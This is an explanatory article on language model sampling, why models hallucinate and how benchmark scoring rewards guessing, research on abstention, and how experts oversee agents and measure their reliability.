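# Expert oversight of language models, and whether to present them as tools or as agents

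## What is a probabilistic language model, and what does overseeing one involve?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and writes by repeatedly choosing one. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text and then adjust to follow instructions. In the last few years, developers have also connected these models to email, files, browsers and company software, so a model that drafts an email can now send it too.

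Companies, regulators and researchers want people to supervise a language model's work because its mistakes can read as smoothly as its correct answers. In expert oversight, someone who could do the task, or judge it, without the model's help directs the model and checks its work. That person's job depends a good deal on how the model produces text.

### Choosing the next word

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, most of which are whole words and the rest fragments of words. It uses the text so far to compute each token's probability of coming next, for every token in a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. The probabilities can be very spread out. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026)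 gives an example in which the text so far is "The study found that". A model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens.

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra a probability of 60%, Sydney 30%, Melbourne 8% and Perth 2% (these figures are made up). If the software draws at random in those proportions, it will name the wrong city in about four runs out of ten. If it always takes the most likely candidate, a method called greedy decoding, it will write Canberra every time. Barolo notes that greedy decoding tends to make longer text dull and repetitive. Drawing at random from the whole vocabulary makes longer text stop making sense, because there are so many unlikely tokens that the software picks one fairly often.

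Most systems compromise by using a setting called temperature, written T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. At T = 0.5, this squares each probability before rescaling. Canberra's 0.60 becomes 0.36, the four squares sum to about 0.457, and Canberra's new probability is 0.36/0.457, or about 79%. At T = 2, the software takes square roots instead, which brings the probabilities closer together.

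| Candidate | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 100% | 79% | 60% | 44% |
| Sydney | 0% | 20% | 30% | 31% |
| Melbourne | 0% | 1% | 8% | 16% |
| Perth | 0% | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

Setting the temperature to zero would mean dividing by zero, so by convention the software picks the most likely candidate instead. Some newer models, including GPT-5, no longer have a temperature setting, but users can set how much reasoning the model writes before it answers.

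### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

Someone who warns that a language model is "probabilistic" might mean that its answers change from run to run, that it assigns more confidence to some answers than to others, or that it is sometimes wrong. These are separate properties, and people who confuse them tend to choose the wrong remedy.

Variation between runs comes mostly from the random draw, so temperature zero removes most of it. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, describes this setting as "near-deterministic". In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" while eight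 gave "New York City". The texts differed because computers round long decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depended on how many requests the server was processing together. Fixing the order made all 1,000 texts identical but slowed the system, so how much a system varies is partly an engineering choice. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this rounding noise matters most for tokens of middling probability, where a small change can alter which candidate ranks first.

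A model's probabilities indicate how confident it is. A model that gives "Canberra" 99% is more confident than one that gives it 60%, even if both write "Canberra". How useful these numbers are depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. A token's probability is only a rough guide to confidence in a fact, because the same fact can be worded in several ways. For example, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" both correctly describe where Feynman was born, so they split the probability between them.

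Asking the model directly is not obviously better. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, had language models rate the difficulty of graduate economics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them, then compared the ratings with the same models' accuracy. The models correctly answered 67% of the problems they rated easiest, 68% of the next group, 59% of the third and 38% of the group they rated hardest. The ratings separated out the very hard problems but were not much use for ranking the rest.

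A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. If we swap two numbers in the Australian example, so that Sydney has 60% and Canberra 30%, lowering the temperature makes the right answer less likely. The system gives the right answer in 30% of runs at T = 1, in about 20% at T = 0.5, and never at T = 0, where it writes "Sydney" every time.

Akimitsu's main experiment found a similar result without invented numbers. Thirty-eight models answered sixty microeconomics problems, each with a single verified answer, at temperature zero and five times per version. Some versions contained a red herring, an irrelevant passage. Average consistency was between 0.86 and 0.88, on a scale where 1 means the same final answer on all five runs, while accuracy was between 44% and 62%, depending on the version. In about a fifth of model-problem pairs, the model failed all ten attempts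 at the versions without a red herring. The red herring cut accuracy by about twelve percentage points, but the models still gave explanations almost as often, and their answers still followed from their written reasoning. A reader could not have detected the errors from the form of the response alone. Akimitsu concludes that detection requires something outside the response, such as a verified answer or an independent solver.

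The accuracy figures are not a reliable error rate for ordinary use, because the problems were hard and sixteen of the models can reason at length but did not under the default settings used. But the gap between repeating an answer and getting it right also applies to ordinary use. A buyer who demands the same output every time can mostly get it, but will learn very little from that consistency about whether the output is true.

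### From text to actions

An agent here is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions as well as writing text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the model plus a harness, which is ordinary computer code that assembles the prompts, calls the tools, tracks progress and runs the loop.

The model still does nothing except produce tokens. Barolo's example is a question about today's weather in Vienna. A model alone can only make something up or admit that it cannot say. Given a weather tool, it writes a short structured request that names a function and a city. The surrounding application runs the function, pastes the result into the text, and calls the model again to write the reply. Memory works in much the same way. As Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, point out, a language model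 is stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the software puts it back into the prompt. (They also doubt that such systems deserve to count as agents in the normal sense.)

The remaining part is permission to act. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes how users of the company's Claude products can mark each kind of action as always allowed, allowed with approval, or blocked. For example, a user might let the agent read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation.

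The same document has an everyday example, expanded here with a few details. An employee photographs the receipts from a business trip and asks an agent to file them. The harness combines that request with its standing instructions (say, to flag anything over a hundred dollars) and a list of the available tools. The model writes a plan to transcribe each photo, pull out the vendor and amount, choose a category, and submit the expense. It then writes a request to the expense system for the first receipt. The harness checks the permission, either runs the request or stops to ask the employee, and adds the system's reply to the text. The model moves on to the next receipt. When it reaches the hotel bill, the expense system replies that the charge exceeds the nightly cap. The prompt doesn't include the cap, so the model outputs a question about whether to look up the expense policy on the shared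 drive. The employee agrees, the harness fetches the policy and adds it to the prompt, and the model continues.

The seller chose that example, and it runs smoothly. The model might also have misread a blurred total on the second receipt. In a chatbot, the mistake would stay on the screen until somebody used it, but here it could be entered in the accounts before anybody checked it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement, and argues that this is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while a crude one that runs sums unsupervised all day has a lot. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) observes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. This obscures the distinction,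 because a high score does not settle how long anyone should leave the agent alone.

### Forms of oversight

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that the usual recommendation, a "human in the loop", can refer to several different safeguards: the person might set a goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch, intervene, inspect the final product or investigate after an accident. Most of these roles involve directing the task, checking the result, approving single actions, or monitoring with the power to stop the system. Expertise helps with each of these in a different way.

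Directing happens mainly before the work begins, when the person tells the agent what to do, what would count as finished, and what it must not touch. An accountant handing over those receipts would mention the nightly cap in the request and so avoid the problem with the hotel bill, but a new employee who hasn't heard of the cap couldn't. Feng and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the user does all the long-term planning and calls on the agent only for support, and they recommend it for high-stakes work that takes a lot of expertise. In a looser version, the agent proposes a plan, which the user edits and approves as a whole. Anthropic offers this in its coding product and says that users tend to want to exercise judgment over the plan more than over individual steps.

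Checking the result means deciding whether to accept, correct or discard finished work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a patient. The radiologist can look at the scan and reach a separate conclusion. Someone who cannot do that can only judge whether the report sounds right, which is not enough to catch errors in derivations like Akimitsu's, which were fluent but wrong.

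A person who is competent to check a model's output may still not check it carefully. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, can affect people who would have spotted the error had they worked alone. Checking the result also misses anything the result does not show. For example, an agent can produce a flawless spreadsheet after deleting a file that somebody wanted.

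Requiring a person to approve each action can, in principle, catch such problems, because the agent halts until the person agrees. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the approver has to assess each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the overall plan, the agent's earlier actions and what might go wrong next. People who face many approval requests in a row stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

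Writers on oversight disagree about how to classify a person's approval of each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the strongest and slowest kind of control, and adds that it degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows Kevin Baum and Johann Laux in taking a stricter view. On this view, if a process cannot produce anything without a person's approval, that person is part of the process, and oversight proper belongs to somebody outside it who can override what it does. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Both sides accept that routine approval provides no protection, and the practical test seems to be whether the approver would have refused a bad request.

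Monitoring leaves the agent running while a person watches and steps in when necessary. Gaube and colleagues stress that intervening takes both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to do something about it. Expertise supplies only the understanding, so an expert also needs a means of control, such as a stop button. Experts can tell a bad action from one that is merely unusual, which novices mostly cannot. Different experts also see different faults. A senior radiologist auditing diagnoses can recognise a missed haemorrhage, while a developer or safety officer who follows thousands of cases may notice that the system's performance is slipping, which no single scan would reveal.

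The EU's AI Act requires several of these at once for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and halt the system. For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

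Two disputes follow from this. The first is about how much checking a language model's work needs, and whether people can do it. Gaube and colleagues regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but one that fails easily. They set out three increasingly demanding standards for it: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and performing better together than either person or system would alone. Mitchell and colleagues think that long use of AI weakens the skills an overseer needs, so that current ways of building agents undermine the safeguard they depend on. The second dispute is about what sellers should tell buyers. A company can present its product as an assistive tool whose output a competent person must check, or as an autonomous agent that can take over the work. A buyer who believes the second description has less reason to pay for checking.

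## Why do models state false things, and how often?

How much checking a language model needs depends on how often it is wrong and what it gets wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and no chatbot said it didn't know or asked where the letters came from.

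*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier version of this explanation by the same four authors, three of them at OpenAI. It argues that learning to imitate text leaves a model with errors about facts that follow no pattern, and that the usual way of grading models gives developers little reason to train those errors out.

### Errors that come from imitating text

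In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer adjusts the model to give high probability to the text in an enormous collection. The result is called a base model. Some of its errors come from the collection, which contains misconceptions and conspiracy theories that the model can repeat. But Kalai and colleagues claim that a base model would state falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data were true.

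The proof applies to models that come reasonably close to matching the whole distribution of language, which is the aim of pretraining. A program that doesn't have to match that distribution can easily avoid false statements, for example by always writing "I don't know" or by reciting its training texts, if those are true.

It works by comparing writing with an easier task. Imagine a test made up of true statements and plausible false ones, half of each, where the job is to mark each statement as valid or as an error. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. Let |E| be the number of plausible false statements and |V| the number of valid ones. We count the model as marking a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. Write err_iiv (for "is it valid") for the share of statements it marks wrongly, and err for the share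 of false statements when the same model writes freely. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between how much of the model's own output lies above the 1/|E| threshold and how much of the training text does.

To see why this holds, suppose the model marks a false statement as valid. That statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes the statement more than twice as often as the test contains it. Now suppose the model marks a true statement as an error. It has given that statement very little probability, and since probabilities add up to one, the rest must go to other texts. If the model is calibrated, it can't all go to texts above the threshold. True statements below the threshold can receive at most |V|/|E| in total, so most of it goes to falsehoods. In this sense, producing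 valid text is at least as hard as recognising it.

The correction terms are often small. For a question about someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If a model misjudges 10% of birthday statements on the test, at least about 19.5% minus δ of its own answers to birthday questions will be wrong. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the training text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

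A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns, the way it can learn spelling. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this leads to errors by counting singletons, facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If someone catalogues the butterflies in a forest, the share of sightings that are of species seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, then roughly 20% of birthday questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model has never encountered, and a calibrated base model will get at least about that many wrong.

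The exact result is for a simplified setting in which each question has one randomly chosen right answer. With 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of singletons, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With 20% singletons, 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the two middle terms come to about half a percentage point each, so the bound is about 19% before subtracting δ. With only a million examples it falls to about 8%. For country capitals, which training data repeats constantly, the singleton share is close to zero and the bound says nothing, and models do in fact rarely get capitals wrong.

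Singletons don't explain every error. Most books and articles appear many times online, in CVs, reading lists and databases, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They have a similar explanation for mistakes in counting letters. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

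### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

These bounds apply to base models. Developers train their models further before release, partly to stop them stating falsehoods, and the bounds don't rule out success. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a calculator and a fixed database of answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, though it is badly calibrated in the sense of δ, as the theorem requires. So we need another explanation for why finished products still make things up.

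Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute models' false statements to the way models are graded. Developers compare models on standard tests called benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. If a model has a 5% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and admitting ignorance earns zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but under its grading instructions such a reply might score lower than a fairly helpful answer that contains hallucinations.

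Two older OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it declined more questions, and probably not because it knew less.

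The remedy they propose is to make wrong answers cost something. Let t be the confidence below which we would rather have no answer. A right answer earns 1 point, abstention (declining to answer instead of guessing) earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version gives it as 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 60% sure then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 75% it breaks even, and at 90% it expects to gain 0.6.

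| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and the American SAT used to do it. Kalai and colleagues add that the penalty should be stated in the question itself, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless.

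In February 2026 they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With no penalty stated, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28 per 100 questions to about 9, but it also cut the right ones from 71 to 61, which would lower the model's score on an accuracy leaderboard. When the prompt stated the scoring, a version of the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but far too little. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

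This explains well why guessing persists, but it somewhat understates the responsibility of developers, who decide which scores to advertise and which behaviour to train for. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that abstains when the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers may still guess when the prompt doesn't mention one.

### How often current models are wrong

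At least one prominent benchmark does penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) launched with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, in fields such as health, law and software engineering, to test the knowledge stored in the model itself. Its net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions, which is the rule above with t = 0.5. At the launch in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 still has a net score of 67 out of 100 at its maximum effort setting, the highest of any model.

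The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it excludes the questions that the model answered correctly. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model answered wrongly, answered only partly or declined to answer.

Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it must have given about 79 − 67 = 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its hallucination rate was about 57%, which is those 12 wrong answers divided by the 21 questions it failed to answer correctly. Of the 91 answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 13% were wrong, though someone who heard only the hallucination rate might think most were. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at its high setting, had a hallucination rate of 4%. That would mean four wrong answers per 100 questions if it answered none correctly, or two if it answered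 half correctly.

The most accurate model had a hallucination rate about fourteen times Gemini's. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and a program that declined every question would score 0%.

Accuracy and errors can also rise together as a company updates its models. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). The newer model therefore gave about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions, and the older one about 22. The extra right and wrong answers cancelled out, so the two models had the same net score.

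Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Fable 5.2 gives the same answers but the penalty for each wrong one rises from 1 to 3, its score falls from 67 to 79 − 36 = 43. At a penalty of 9 its score falls to −29, and someone for whom wrong answers are that harmful would be better off with a model that never answered.

These figures don't measure how often models err in everyday use, because the questions are deliberately hard and many products can search the web, which reduces hallucinations. But search doesn't eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing, and that search may not help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word.

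### Teaching models to abstain

Gemini's 4% shows that a strong model can usually refrain from answering when it doesn't have the right answer. Research on smaller, openly available models gives some idea of why other models answer anyway.

A model may answer a question falsely even though it contains a usable signal that it can't answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Just before each model wrote its first token, they took its score for the most likely way of starting an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely way of starting an admission such as "I don't know". When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the answerable one had the larger difference about 81% of the time. But for 27% of the unanswerable questions, the score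 for starting an answer was still higher than the score for starting an admission.

Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those in the model. Components in earlier layers pushed the model towards answering, and those in later layers counteracted them, often too weakly. A small add-on program that read these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the model's own scores.

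In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate selector to decide which of a model's answers to show, without changing the model itself. Qwen3-14B wrote an answer, the selector estimated the probability that it was correct, and the system showed the answer only if that probability exceeded a threshold. They compared this with a simpler filter that used the original model's calibrated confidence. On a set of trivia questions, the filter showed answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector showed answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong.

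The improvement only partly carried over to a second dataset, NQ-Open. The selector beat the filter on average, but 43% of the answers it showed were marked wrong, and it scored below a system that always abstained. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because they were worded differently, but a partial human review did not clearly show that the selector did better than always abstaining. An organisation that buys a model with a good record of abstaining on public trivia would be wise to retest the model on its own documents. Terven and colleagues also tried training the model itself to abstain, with inconclusive results.

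### Proving a theorem and getting a date wrong

Models still make mistakes like these in the same year that they solved famous open problems. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, which solved a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. On December 2, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal Anthropic model found the counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

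The difference is mostly that a model can try to construct a proof it doesn't have, because a theorem follows from definitions and earlier results. It can attempt a step, notice a contradiction, go back and try something else. But reasoning won't produce the birthday of someone who appears in one obituary. Similarly, a mathematician can often rederive a forgotten formula, but not a forgotten phone number.

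Proofs also leave more room to discard failures. A lab can run many attempts and publish the one that works, and software can check a formal proof line by line. A user who asks a chatbot for a date usually gets one attempt with no such filter. A solved conjecture is therefore weak evidence that a model will get a date right in a client's biography, and a wrong date is no reason to doubt the theorem. Reasoning still isn't safe in general, as Akimitsu's fluent but wrong economics derivations show.

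### Does "probabilistic" mean that an expert must check?

The fact that language models are probabilistic doesn't by itself mean that an expert must check their work, though people often argue that it does. Many reliable methods use chance. The standard test for whether a large number is prime picks numbers at random, and after forty rounds the chance that it passes a composite number is below one in a trillion trillion. People rely on the result without having a number theorist review it. Language models can also still make errors when the element of chance is removed, as the Sydney example showed.

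Another problem with the argument is that it applies to human experts, who make mistakes and sometimes give different answers to the same question on different days. If the possibility of error were enough to require expert review, the expert's review would need to be reviewed too.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, defend something closer to the original claim. They call hallucination "an intrinsic property of probabilistic language models" and offer a proof that it is inevitable. They list all possible models and all possible questions in order, then define the true answer to the first question as something other than what the first model says, the true answer to the second as something other than what the second model says, and so on. Under this definition, every model is wrong about at least one question.

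But the proof doesn't involve probability. It treats each model as a fixed rule that turns a question into an answer, so it applies equally to a program with no randomness. It also doesn't show how often a model will meet a question that it gets wrong, and it counts "I don't know" as a failure whenever a true answer exists. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that no model will answer everything correctly, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain. These positions are compatible if we distinguish failing to answer from stating something false, and only false statements can mislead someone who trusts the model.

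A better argument for checking would start from how often the model errs on the task in question, whether the person using the output would notice, and how much harm an unnoticed error would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Some errors, such as code that won't run, are obvious without expertise. Others can be caught by looking something up, as when a clerk checks a birthday against a register. But finding a subtle mistake in a derivation may take someone who could have done the derivation.

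Suppose 13% of a model's answers are wrong, an expert's check costs $20, and the expert catches 80% of errors (the last two figures are made up). Each check then prevents an error about 10% of the time, so it pays for itself if an error costs more than about $190. If only 1% of answers are wrong, the break-even cost rises to $2,500. An agent that takes many steps has more chances to go wrong, which lowers the break-even cost again. If the expert catches only 10% of errors, checking pays for itself only if an error costs more than about $1,500, even at the 13% error rate.

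## How dependable are models that act over many steps?

Developers usually report an agent's performance as the share of tasks it completes. That figure leaves out which tasks the agent fails and whether it fails the same ones each time, and both affect how much checking it needs.

Two agents that each complete 80% of refund requests can differ in how consistently they do so. A steady agent always fails the same fifth of requests, such as those involving two currencies. An erratic agent has an 80% chance of completing any request, independently on each attempt. If a company runs every request through each agent five times, the steady agent completes 80% of the requests on all five runs. The erratic agent does so for only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of them, because it has to succeed five times in a row.

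| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Requests completed on all five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Requests completed at least once in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |

Once the company notices the pattern, it can send two-currency requests to its staff and leave the rest to the steady agent. No such rule works for the erratic agent, so the staff must either check every refund or accept that a fifth will be wrong. But the erratic agent is better when checking takes little effort, because it can succeed on a retry, while the steady agent fails the same tasks every time. If the job is to write code that passes a set of tests, software can rerun the erratic agent until the tests pass, which takes 1.25 attempts on average.

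Real agents fall in between. Toloka, a vendor, tested 18 models on routine office work in *Agents don’t have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 52% of tasks on all five runs, and about 60% under the most generous scoring. An agent that failed at random and had a 60% chance of success on each run would solve only 8% of tasks all five times, so GPT-5.5 must have failed mostly the same tasks each time. This consistency helps a buyer only if somebody can tell in advance which tasks it will fail.

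### Multiplying the chances of error

People who doubt that agents can do long tasks often multiply the success rates of the individual steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of getting 70 steps right (0.99⁷⁰). AI Accelerator Institute's *AI agents keep breaking in production* uses a rate of 85% per step, which gives only a 20% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake.

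| Success per step | 10 steps | 70 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20% | 0.001% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 49% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95% |

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes, usually wrongly, that every step is equally likely to fail whatever happened before and that a single mistake ruins the task.

Mistakes tend to cluster in tasks that an agent finds hard. Suppose nine tasks in ten are familiar and the agent gets 99.9% of their steps right, while the tenth is unfamiliar and it gets 90.9% right. The average is still 99% per step. Over 70 steps, though, the agent completes about 93% of the familiar tasks and almost none of the unfamiliar ones, for an overall success rate of 84% instead of 49%. (These figures are made up, as are those in the next paragraph.)

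Agents can also notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors before they do any damage, only 0.1% of steps go wrong for good, and its chance of finishing 70 steps rises to 93%. How often it catches errors depends on the feedback it gets. Code that won't run produces an error message, so the model can try again. A misread total on a blurred receipt may produce no message, so the wrong number stays in the prompt for every later step. Multiplying per-step success rates therefore shows the risk in long tasks that give little feedback, but it's a poor way to predict how often an agent will finish a task, which is better measured directly.

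### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, all at Princeton, 2026) borrows from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than average performance. The paper divides reliability into four dimensions and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
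|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | The agent's calibration, and whether it is more confident on tasks it completes than on tasks it fails |
| Safety | How many tasks the agent finishes without breaking a rule, and how serious the violations are |

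The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% could still have a high average.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They also reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and asked each agent afterwards to rate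 its confidence from 0 to 100.

For outcome consistency, let p be the share of a task's five runs that succeed. The task scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and close to 0 if they split about evenly. The steady refund agent would score 1. The erratic one would average about 0.49, because some of its tasks would come out the same way five times by luck. GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of the τ-bench tasks, nearly the same rate as both invented agents, and scored 0.83. That is about two thirds of the way from erratic to steady. (An early draft of the paper had a mistake in this formula that gave every task with mixed results a zero, so its consistency scores of 30% to 75% are too low.)

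The next table compares two of the tested models, one of the oldest and OpenAI's newest. The figures come from the team's dashboard (Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*) and Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA: accuracy | 12.9% | 62.8% |
| GAIA: outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| GAIA: overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.79 |
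| τ-bench: accuracy | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| τ-bench: outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| τ-bench: overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.89 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly during two years of rapid gains in capability. Across all 15 models, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the lag, because a score that starts at 0.69 has little room to rise. It may be fairer to compare how much each shortfall shrank. On GAIA, the share of tasks failed fell by 57% between the two models, while the gap between the reliability score and 1 shrank by about a third. On τ-bench, the share of tasks failed fell by 74% and the reliability gap by just over 60%. So reliability clearly lags on GAIA's open-ended tasks, but not by much on τ-bench's customer service tasks.

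Consistency scores can also mislead, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Claude 3 Haiku scores higher than GPT-5.5 for consistency on GAIA largely because it fails nearly every task, so its higher score is not a reason to prefer it.

Other results bear more directly on whether an agent needs oversight. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". On the dashboard, rewording reduced the most sensitive model's accuracy by about a quarter and the least sensitive model's by about 4%. An agent that a buyer has tested with only one set of instructions may therefore do worse with customers, who all write differently.

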